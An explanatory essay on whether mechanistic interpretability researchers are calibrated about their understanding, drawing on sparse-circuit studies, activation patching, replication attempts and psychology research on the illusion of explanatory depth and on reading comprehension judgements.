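# Are interpretability researchers calibrated about how much they understand?

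## What calibration means for claims of mechanistic understanding

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the internal computations that cause it. A neural network is a very large mathematical function that turns an input into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and produces an output. The multipliers, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but this explains little about its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom but would still have to work out how the whole system behaves.

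Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish this work from methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier depends on. They count four current meanings, the broadest of which covers all research on interpreting AI. Only the narrowest, the study of a network's causal mechanisms, commits a researcher to a causal claim.

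Interpretability researchers regularly claim to have worked out how a network performs some task. They are calibrated if their confidence in these claims matches how often the claims are right.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides a small example. The researchers trained small language models (networks that predict the next piece of text) on Python code. They held the great majority of the weights at zero, so that each neuron, one of the network's basic units, connects to only a few others. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The network follows this rule almost perfectly, and the researchers set out to find how.

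Their answer is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they say carries out a particular task. This one has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron takes a positive value on a double mark and a negative value on a single one. Several layers later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The sign of the copied number then determines whether the network predicts a single or double mark. Researchers in the field call each of these two signals a feature, a pattern of internal activity that is supposed to stand for one concept.

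Gao and colleagues tested the account by ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a network to see how the output changes. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the few remaining parts still did the task. They also ablated only the circuits they had found, and performance on the tasks fell badly.

Activation patching is more selective. It copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to test what that activity causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activity, then pastes a chosen piece of it into a run on the Colosseum prompt and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so whatever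 shifts the answer must relate to which landmark is named. In the quotation example, the patch would copy the second neuron's value from a run on a single-quoted string into a run on a double-quoted one, and the network should then close the string with the wrong mark. Gao and colleagues did something close to this with a sparse network and an ordinary one, which they had trained to have corresponding internal activity. They set the quote-type signal in the sparse network to roughly its single-quote value and translated the change into the ordinary network, whose probability of predicting a single quote rose steeply.

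All these experiments bear on faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation, or a circuit run alone, matches what the full network does. Based on them, Gao and colleagues write that they "are confident" about the mechanism for closing strings and "reasonably confident" about a second circuit, which counts brackets. They write only that they "believe" a third circuit works as described. They evidently mean these phrases to express different degrees of confidence, but checking whether those degrees are calibrated requires numbers.

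### Scoring confidence

A person is calibrated if, of all the claims that person holds at 80%, 80% prove true. Overconfidence means that stated confidence runs above the success rate. The usual measure of how good a set of probabilities was is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

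Suppose a researcher is 90% confident in each of ten claims and seven prove true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25. Confidence of 70% in every claim would have scored 0.21, and 50% would have scored 0.25, so in this case being overconfident by twenty percentage points scores as badly as having no opinion.

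Ten claims are a small sample, though. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, three or more would be false about 7% of the time. A researcher can also be calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones, as the researcher who says 70% about everything is on these ten claims. One who gave 90% to the seven true claims and 20% to the three false ones would have a Brier score of 0.019.

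### What can stand in for an outcome

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but no later event settles the claim that a network closes strings in a particular way. The weights are already known, and the dispute is over which description of them is correct. The researcher's own sense of having understood cannot settle it either, since people tend to rate their grasp of a mechanism higher before they try to explain it than afterwards, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. There are three reasonable candidates for what to check such claims against instead.

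One way to test a mechanistic explanation is to use it to predict new behaviour. Gao and colleagues studied a bracket-counting circuit that has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. On their account, it detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If so, a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the network close a flat list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the network close it with only one. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions and found both errors. The second error also appeared in ordinary networks whose circuits they had not traced, so by itself it is weak evidence for this particular circuit. Stronger evidence is that this error tracked the strength of the one internal channel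 that supposedly carries the nesting depth. Such tests are most informative when the researcher writes down a probability beforehand, which few in the field have done.

Another candidate is predicting what an intervention will do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested such predictions for single weights, including those of a sparse Python network from Gao and colleagues. A language model writes a short rule for where in a text a given weight matters. The experimenters then set the weight to zero everywhere and restore it only where the rule applies. If the rule is right, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover almost nothing. A rule passes if it meets both conditions at a 75% standard and covers no more than half of the text,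 since a rule that covered everything would pass trivially.

| Network | Text the rule came from | One fresh text | Reliable over ten fresh texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python network | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary network | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled. Practically none of the weights in the ordinary network had a simple explanation, but someone who read only the first column would believe that about one in eight did. Part of the drop in the last column comes from requiring statistical certainty, which will also reject some rules that are correct but noisy. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

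The remaining candidate is whether a result holds up when other researchers test it. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, rebuilt the method of Gao and colleagues with new networks and new tasks, and mostly reproduced the main result, which is that sparse networks tend to yield smaller circuits that look interpretable. Drori then gave the method a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The method still found a circuit that scored above 95%, with about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for a sensible version of the task. In another test, Drori left one kind of sentence out of the search for circuits. The full network chose the right pronoun in 81% of those sentences, while many of the extracted circuits got nearly all of them wrong. Drori set the removed parts to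 zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages, and suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Drori also did not examine the quotation circuit, so these results don't refute it, but they do lower the confidence that any circuit deserves just for being small and tidy.

It is not obvious what would count as replicating a finding in a different network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five respects in which two circuits might count as the same, including what they do, where they are in the network and when they form during training. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the previous token (a word or piece of a word), across nine training runs for each of four network sizes. The heads formed at a very similar stage, after roughly two billion tokens of training text, but their position varied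 much more. A researcher who is 90% sure that a finding generalises therefore has to say in which respect before anyone can score the claim.

### Three strengths of claim

An experiment can support one version of a claim without supporting a stronger one. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. They argue that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

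The weakest claims are that a part of the network correlates with a behaviour, and observation is enough to support them. If the second neuron in the quotation circuit is positive on double marks and negative on single ones across many strings, an observer can read the type of mark from that neuron, but can't tell from this whether the network uses it.

A researcher has to intervene on a part of the model to claim that it causes a behaviour, and the result then holds for the prompts and the kind of intervention in the experiment. Interventions are also easy to misinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a part in a disrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while disrupting it in a normal run tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can disagree. Disrupting one of two parts changes nothing if the other can produce the behaviour alone, and restoring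 only one changes nothing if the behaviour needs both. An experiment that only disrupts parts or only restores them can therefore miss some of the circuit.

The strongest claim is that the network actually runs the stated algorithm. Joshi and colleagues place words such as "encodes" and "computes", and the phrase "the circuit", at this level because they suggest that the network produces the behaviour in no other way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. The strongest claim requires explanatory faithfulness, so the researcher has to compare the values the explanation implies at each layer with those in the network.

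An explanation can match a network's behaviour and still misdescribe its mechanism. In one of Drori's extracted circuits, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence, while in the full network the same head concentrated on the name. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network with known workings. A popular explanation tool represented the network's chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, yet still matched its behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows that patching can also mislead. A patch can change the output exactly as expected by combining two unrelated patterns, one that varies with the input but has no effect, and one that affects the output but is normally inactive.

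By this standard, the evidence for the quotation circuit is good for the causal claim but incomplete for the strongest claim. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ablation with average values is an imperfect measure and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. Their account is probably right, since the circuit has only nine connections and all of them can be read in the weights, but that judgement rests on an assumption about what else in the network might contribute.

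Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists do. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but it adds little because its coders worked from abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal one.

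### Belief, wording and reception

"Overconfident" can describe what researchers privately believe, what they write in the paper, or what the public takes from it, and each can be wrong independently of the others. A researcher might privately give a circuit a 60% chance of being right, write "the circuit", as is conventional in the field, and leave readers certain. The researcher's private belief may still be perfectly calibrated. A researcher who has no real doubts, but should, can also write a carefully hedged paper.

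Researchers' wording is easier to study than their private beliefs, which are visible only if somebody asks for a number. Joshi and colleagues compared the language of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that 53.5% of the claims they could score allow a stronger reading than the method supports. The most common pattern was describing a patching experiment in the language of the strongest type of claim. The figure is uncertain because a language model did the initial coding, under human oversight, and rates ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models repeated the exercise with a fixed prompt. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". Strong wording does not show that a finding is false either. For example, several groups replicated the findings of one paper whose language about "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm went beyond its method.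 Joshi and colleagues say they measured what a reader could take away, not what the researchers believed.

Readers' impressions also depend partly on texts other than the paper. OpenAI's post about the quotation work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), says that the best models "appear to contain" circuits that implement "exactly that algorithm", and that the connections are both sufficient and necessary for the task. The post reduces the paper's reservation about ablation to the words "in our definition", though it does state plainly that the networks are far smaller than leading ones and that large parts of them remain unexplained. VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* then presented the result to businesses as a way to understand their models' decisions. Gao and colleagues, however, think that networks of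 this kind are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of leading models, and estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of comparable ability.

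## The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, explain some of the devices in writing, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower, and many later experiments have used the same method.

### The original experiments

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the examples showed what explanations of a crossbow would look like at levels 1, 4 and 7. Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as can openers and zippers.

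Next, participants wrote explanations of four of these items and re-rated each one. When Wilson repeated the procedure, he asked people to describe how each step causes the next "in one continuous chain from start to finish". In the original experiment, participants also answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, read an expert's explanation of it, and gave a final rating.

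The drop from the first rating to the later one had a Cohen's d of 0.49 in two of the original studies, according to a later calculation that Gaviria and Corredor cite. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.49 means that the average later rating would fall at about the 31st percentile of the first ratings. The drop varies a lot by device. In an earlier study by Wilson and a colleague, ratings fell reliably for four of five devices, with a d of 0.37 for a can opener and 0.83 for a car's ignition system.

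Rozenblit and Keil also tested knowledge of facts (such as the names of capital cities), film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that ratings for procedures didn't drop at all, and that ratings for facts and film plots dropped much less than those for devices. This contrast rules out the simplest explanations. If people just overrated themselves in general, or always gave lower ratings the second time, ratings for all four kinds of knowledge should have dropped by similar amounts.

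### Replications and a check against judges

A falling rating shows that people changed their minds, but not that the first rating was too high or that the second was right. Checking that requires an outside standard. In the three preregistered studies in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024), with 607 participants in total, five trained judges per study scored the written explanations on the same 7-point scale. The studies were mainly designed to test whether feeling powerful makes the illusion worse, and found that it hardly does.

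| Study | Participants | What they explained | First rating | Second rating | Judges' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | Devices | 2.57 | 2.22 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 81 | Procedures | 4.34 | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 202 | Devices | 3.38 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| 3 | 242 | Devices | 4.22 | 3.82 | 2.92 |

(The figures for the first study, and the judges' figure for the second, are simple averages over the high-power and low-power groups.)

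Ratings for devices fell in all three studies, while ratings for procedures such as tying a tie did not reliably change. The studies therefore replicate both the basic effect and the finding that it is limited to mechanisms.

Explaining a device lowered people's self-ratings whether or not those ratings had been too high compared with the judges' scores. Before explaining, participants in the third study rated themselves 1.3 points higher than the judges rated them, and afterwards they were still 0.9 points too high. In the second study, participants' first ratings were close to the judges' scores, and their lower ratings after explaining were further away.

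Small gaps between participants' and judges' ratings mean little, since the judges in the first study were undergraduates with some training in scoring, and people may know more than they write down. A gap of 1.3 points is harder to dismiss. The second study used students and offered vouchers for the best performance, which may have made them more careful. Participants in the third study were 45 years old on average, and their chance of a prize did not depend on their performance.

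Wilson's two experiments tested whether explaining some devices also changes how well people think they understand others. In the first, 69 students rated how well they understood twelve household devices, explained six of them, and then re-rated all twelve. The average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40, and it fell more for the six devices that students had not explained. In the second, 133 students came back after about a week. Their ratings for the devices they had explained had risen slightly but were still well below where they started. They also gave low ratings to devices that were new to the experiment, averaging 2.91. Explaining these lowered the average only to 2.82, a difference that could easily be chance. Wilson suggests that ratings may have had little room left to fall. One session of explaining seems to make people more modest about their understanding of similar devices for at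 least a week.

### Where high first ratings come from

One proposed cause of the illusion is that people mistake knowing what a device such as a stapler does and how to operate it for knowing how it works inside. Everyday English makes this mistake easy because "how it works" can mean either. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves.

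Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this idea by asking 329 students how well they understood the workings of 41 devices. Half of the students saw a picture of each whole device. The other half saw its parts, for example a car with the bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for parts, with a clear difference for every device except the spray bottle. In a second experiment, Zemla and Corral replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions and did not tell students whether their answers were right. Students who answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than those who answered questions about functions.

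The students in the first experiment didn't have to explain anything, so a reminder that devices have internal parts was enough to lower ratings by more than a point. The experiment doesn't show which group was better calibrated, because it didn't test what the students knew about the devices.

Confusing function with mechanism is probably only part of the cause. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides and earthquakes, which have no function. It was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion was a small factor. They also found that people gave higher first ratings to devices with more of their parts visible. If seeing parts made people more modest, those ratings should have been lower. Zemla and Corral point out that such devices also tend to have fewer parts, which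 may make them easier to understand.

In 2010, Adam Alter and two colleagues proposed another cause, which is that people think about devices abstractly, in terms of their general purpose, and so overlook the details. They reported that the illusion shrank when they asked people how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, instead of how a pen works. Körner and colleagues tested for the same link in their second and third studies by measuring whether participants preferred abstract descriptions of an action (making a list is "getting organized") or concrete ones ("writing things down"). This preference was unrelated to the drop in ratings. They also examined the six central p-values from Alter's studies. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no effect, so real effects tend to produce many very small ones. Alter's were spread more evenly than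 even weak studies of a real effect would usually produce. Six values are not many, but together with the failed replications, they suggest that the abstract-thinking explanation has little support.

People also seem to count what others know as their own knowledge. Wilson describes experiments by Sloman and Rabb in which people read about invented phenomena and rated their own understanding higher if the text said that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to access. Other researchers have found that people think they know more when they believe they can look something up online. The experiments with invented phenomena are especially convincing because participants could not have known anything about the mechanism beforehand.

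### Objections to the illusion

Some critics think the drop might be regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. If a student's first rating is unusually high partly by chance, the next one will probably be lower. Wilson argues against this explanation because ratings stayed low after a week, but a rating that was high by chance should also be lower a week later. A stronger objection is that regression to the mean raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so it cannot explain a fall in the average unless the experimenters selected items because people had rated them highly. Wilson and Körner's group both chose in advance which devices people would explain.

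A more serious worry is that people may change how they use the scale. After an hour of difficult questions, a participant might decide that a 4 requires better understanding than they first thought. That would explain why Wilson's students also lowered their ratings for devices they had not explained. Wilson also reports on a 2023 study by Meyers and colleagues in which a control group copied out an explanation instead of writing their own. Their ratings also fell, though less than those of people who had to explain something, so at least part of the usual drop must come from something other than failing to explain.

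A change of scale doesn't explain everything either, since it should also affect procedures. In both of Wilson's experiments, people who considered their explanations less complete lowered their ratings more, as they would if they were responding to gaps they had noticed. A more objective measure, the number of causal links that coders counted in each explanation, predicted the drop in the first experiment but not reliably in the second.

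Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suggest that participants may have misread the first question. If someone takes "how well do you understand how a zipper works?" to mean "can you use a zipper?", a high rating may be accurate. The later drop in ratings would then show only that the person had come to interpret the question differently. The crossbow training should have prevented some of this, because it showed people what kind of explanation the experimenters had in mind. The Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding* quotes Rozenblit and Keil's report that warning people of a later test made the drop smaller but did not remove it. Misreading also cannot explain why participants in Körner's third study still rated themselves 0.9 points higher than the judges did after writing their explanations, since by then they must have known what the question meant.

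The illusion therefore seems real, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of people's overconfidence. Some of the drop reflects a change in how they use the scale or understand the question, and some overconfidence can remain after they have explained the device.

### Experts and scientists

Expertise may not cure the illusion. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people how well they could explain various topics and then had them write full explanations. Expertise made people more confident that they could explain a topic, but after writing the explanations they were surprised by how limited their understanding was.

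The result depended on the kind of expertise. People with more education accurately judged their understanding of generally familiar topics, but overestimated their understanding of topics related to the field they had studied. In Gaviria and Corredor's examples, graduates could judge how well they would explain wifi or birth control devices, but overestimated how well they could explain the laws of thermodynamics or object-oriented programming if these belonged to their own training. However, a degree in a subject is a fairly weak form of expertise. A graduate may not have thought about thermodynamics for years, while a researcher works on the same problem every day.

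One possible reason for the pattern is that people's ratings partly reflect what they think they ought to know. In earlier experiments, Gaviria and Corredor found larger drops when people considered it desirable to be able to explain a topic. But they found no direct effect of desirability in their 2024 experiment, in which 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, so the explanation remains uncertain.

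Philosophers and psychologists suspected early on that scientists might have the same problem. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that scientists, too, may have one without the other. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent views that scientists may not differ much from laypeople in this respect. In his account, science works anyway, partly because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. If he is right, a field can make progress even if its individual members are badly calibrated.

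*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes several ways such illusions arise in research. The essay contains no measurements of scientists' confidence, but some of the illusions it describes are unlikely to arise with everyday objects such as zippers.

The most relevant error here is mistaking successful prediction for understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues recall that in the 1690s somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was most likely. Newton calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Anyone who checked only his answer to the original question would have concluded that he understood it. The previous section described a better kind of test, in which Gao and colleagues used their account of a bracket-counting circuit to predict errors on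 unusual inputs.

Experts can agree on the data and the predictions but disagree about what they mean. Shiffrin and colleagues discuss a puzzle that the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967. At a school, the boys' average weight stays the same over the year, and so does the girls'. But if a boy and a girl start the year at the same weight, the boy will on average be heavier at the end. One of Lord's two imaginary statisticians concludes that nothing happened to either group, and the other concludes that boys gained more weight than girls. Lord thought the second conclusion was absurd, but respected statisticians have defended it ever since. They still disagree with him even though the puzzle involves only two straight lines through a set of points.

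Shiffrin and colleagues also point out that a researcher may understand an analysis well on the day of submission, and years later remember little more than the conclusion while still feeling that they understand it. They think it is hard to tell how often scientists know that their understanding is incomplete. Scientists may be more willing to admit this for complex subjects than for ones that look simple, and reviewers and editors reward strong conclusions in either case. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes a similar problem in psychology, where simple explanations can make researchers feel they have understood something complicated.

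### People who use explanations of AI systems

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people without a technical background who were using explanations of an AI system. The researchers observed 40 participants in moderated sessions and then tested their hypotheses on 107 crowd workers. Participants played private lenders on an invented lending platform. The AI system was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which used seven characteristics of each borrower to vote on whether that borrower would default.

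Participants saw 16 loan requests, with each characteristic shaded according to its Shapley value. This is the characteristic's share of the difference between the model's prediction for a borrower and its average prediction. If the average predicted risk of default were 30% and the model predicted 45% for one borrower, that borrower's Shapley values would add up to 15 percentage points.

An explanation of this kind covers only one borrower, so participants had to work out for themselves how the model behaves in general. Chromik and colleagues found that participants rated their understanding of the model lower after answering questions that tested it. The researchers had expected this for two reasons. People may turn a few examples into a general rule that doesn't hold for other borrowers. They may also feel that they know how the model works once they know which characteristics it uses,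 although the effect of one characteristic can depend on the others, which the separate values don't show.

Professionals may be almost as prone to the illusion. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took the pictures from interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. But they were mostly using tools other people had built, whereas mechanistic interpretability researchers usually design their own experiments.

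### Researchers who can run experiments

None of these studies asked interpretability researchers to rate and explain their own findings, so applying the results to them takes some judgement. The biggest difference is that participants had to explain a sewing machine from memory, without taking one apart, whereas an interpretability researcher can intervene in the network. If the account of the quotation circuit is wrong about which neuron carries the type of quotation mark, changing that neuron will not have the predicted effect, even if the researcher never noticed a gap in the explanation.

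Researchers have also usually written out their explanation by the time they publish, so a published claim resembles the second rating in these experiments more than the first. The usual drop between the two ratings is therefore weak evidence of how overconfident published claims are. The more relevant result is that people still overrated themselves after explaining in Körner's third study, though not in the second. Writing a detailed explanation probably improves calibration but doesn't guarantee it. Judges could compare an explanation of a zipper with what engineers know, but no such reference exists for the mechanisms inside a language model.

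Some of the proposed causes apply at least as strongly to interpretability. Körner and colleagues mention that explanations have no definite end point, so people can't easily tell when one is complete. The same is true of a circuit, which researchers can describe at the level of layers, neurons or single weights. Another cause, which Chromik and colleagues list from the original work, is that people who can name the main parts of a system tend to assume they understand the levels below. Calling a neuron a "quote type" feature could have this effect if nobody has checked how later layers use it. Researchers can also look up every weight in the network, which might inflate their confidence as internet access does for other people. This last suggestion is speculative, as none of these experiments tested it.

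Experiments can also make researchers more confident than the results justify. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that researchers tend to stop looking for a better explanation once a prediction succeeds. In interpretability, this is dangerous when a wrong explanation would have passed the same test. For example, the method still found a high-scoring circuit for Drori's nonsense task. An experiment justifies confidence only to the extent that it would probably have failed if the explanation were wrong.

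Running the experiment also mainly helps the person who runs it. Most people with an opinion about a particular circuit have only read about it in a paper, and their confidence depends on how well they can judge what they understood.

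## How well people judge what they have understood from reading

Psychologists use the term metacomprehension for people's judgement of how well they have understood a text. They measure its accuracy by comparing these judgements with scores on a test of the text. In experiments since the 1980s, mostly with students, people have usually been only somewhat better than chance at telling which texts they understood well and which they understood badly.

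### The standard experiment

Participants read several texts, rate their understanding of each one or predict a test score, and then take a test on each. Researchers who want to measure understanding rather than memory ask questions that require an inference. *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (Glenberg and Epstein, 1987) used a paragraph about the theory of "organic unity" in music, according to which no part of a successful work could stand on its own. Participants then had to decide whether the theory explains why musicians can often perform a single movement without the others. The paragraph never mentions movements, so participants had to infer that the theory doesn't explain this.

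Absolute accuracy is how close a reader's predicted scores are to their actual scores, and it shows whether the reader is overconfident. Relative accuracy is whether the reader scores higher on the texts for which they predicted higher scores. In the invented example below, a reader took five tests, each scored out of ten.

| Text | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
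| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 |

The reader predicted 7.0 on average and scored 5.2, and so was overconfident by 1.8 points. The usual measure of relative accuracy is the Goodman-Kruskal gamma, which compares the texts in pairs:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of concordant pairs, in which the text with the higher prediction also has the higher score. D is the number of discordant pairs, in which that text has the lower score. Ties don't count. The five texts make ten pairs, of which three are discordant (texts 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 3 and 5) and seven are concordant, so gamma is (7 − 3) / (7 + 3) = 0.4. A gamma of 1 means the predictions put every pair in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

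If this reader had lowered every prediction by two points, the overconfidence would have vanished, but gamma would still be 0.4. Someone can therefore have good absolute accuracy but poor relative accuracy, or the reverse. Calibration is a kind of absolute accuracy, but Glenberg and Epstein use "calibration of comprehension" for gamma, which measures relative accuracy. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* lists the Brier score as a measure of absolute accuracy, though the score also partly reflects relative accuracy.

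### Average accuracy and why it varies

*Metacomprehension* (Dunlosky and Lipko, 2007) reviewed over two decades of research on how well people judge their comprehension of texts and called their accuracy "quite poor". Reviews from that period put the average correlation between people's judgements and their test scores at 0.2 to 0.3. A larger analysis, *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020), pooled 145 groups of readers from 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). If that figure were a gamma correlation, the text a reader rated higher would also have the better score in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Another meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), opens by calling learners "strikingly poor"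 at monitoring their comprehension.

The reviews agree fairly well, but individual studies differ much more, partly because of the participants' ages. Engelen, Camp and colleagues (2018) report in *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* that studies of children have found gammas of zero or below, compared with a typical 0.27 for adults. Prinz and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on whether participants had practice texts, when they made their predictions, and the format of the test questions. In *Effects of Text Difficulty and Adults' Age on Relative Calibration of Comprehension* (2002), adults predicted their performance best on texts of medium difficulty, even though they could read harder ones.

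People also judge their comprehension less accurately when the texts they read are similar. Hildenbrand, Sarmento and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual Overlap Among Texts Impedes Comprehension Monitoring*, randomly assigned people to texts whose concepts overlapped a little or a lot. Accuracy was at the usual level when overlap was low and significantly lower when it was high. This is a problem for specialists, who mostly read papers that share many concepts.

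Low correlations might also come from poor tests, since a reader can get a single true-or-false question right by luck. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987) argue in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* that unreliable tests cannot account for the poor results. Dunlosky and Lipko think the usual method may still hold accuracy down, and present evidence that people can do much better with a different one. An average correlation of about 0.24 is therefore a good estimate of how people perform in the standard experiment, but probably isn't the limit of their ability.

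### What readers base their judgements on

The leading explanation is that people cannot observe their own understanding directly and have to infer it from cues. Some cues, such as interest in a topic or familiarity with it, exist before reading, so they can't reflect what a particular text taught. Others come from reading the text, such as how easy it was to read (its fluency) or how many details come to mind afterwards. These are better guides, but a reader can follow every sentence and remember the details without seeing how they fit together. *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention* names the ability to explain a text's content as a better cue than familiarity or ease.

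Readers could get better evidence of how much they understood by trying to recall the content before rating themselves. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) concluded from a series of experiments that readers don't do this spontaneously.

People who judge their understanding by weak cues can be satisfied with a text that contradicts itself. In *The illusion of knowing* (1982), Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein wrote texts in which adjacent sentences contradicted each other, and told readers to look for contradictions. Some readers missed them and still rated their comprehension as high.

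People can also feel they have understood an explanation that is wrong. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) showed 149 students, most of whom knew little physics, either a correct video about force or one that taught common misconceptions, such as the idea that a moving object stores force until it runs out. Students who saw the wrong video came away with more misconceptions, but believed just as strongly that they had understood the topic. The researchers had expected the wrong explanation to feel more convincing because it fits everyday experience, but found no such difference.

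Someone can understand an account of a circuit perfectly and still be wrong about the network if the account is wrong. Reading experiments don't test for this failure, because they assume that the text is right and test only whether the reader understood it. Shiffrin and colleagues list a related illusion in science, in which people who receive an explanation believe that the person giving it understands the subject well and that the explanation is complete.

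### Physics and music students

Glenberg and Epstein first thought the poor results might not apply to experts. They seemed to judge their own understanding of what they read quite well, but the examples they thought of were all from their own field. To test this, they recruited 70 people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had taken at least two university courses in physics or music theory. Each participant read 16 paragraphs on physics and 16 on music over two days. After each day's reading, they rated, for each text, their confidence from 1 to 6 that they could judge an inference from it, and then judged one as true or false.

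Average gamma was 0.06 for the music texts and 0.02 for the physics texts, neither reliably different from zero. So within a field, participants' confidence before the test barely predicted which questions they would get right. When Glenberg and Epstein calculated gamma across both fields, it was 0.18 on the first day and 0.30 on the second.

They explain this by self-classification. A physics student correctly expects to do better on physics than on music, and so rates the physics texts higher without checking how well they understood each one. To test this account, they replaced each participant's 32 ratings with two numbers calculated from the courses the person had taken, one for all the music texts and one for all the physics texts. These numbers gave an average gamma of 0.22, compared with 0.20 for the participants' own ratings, so someone who knew only a student's course list could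 have predicted the results as well as the student did.

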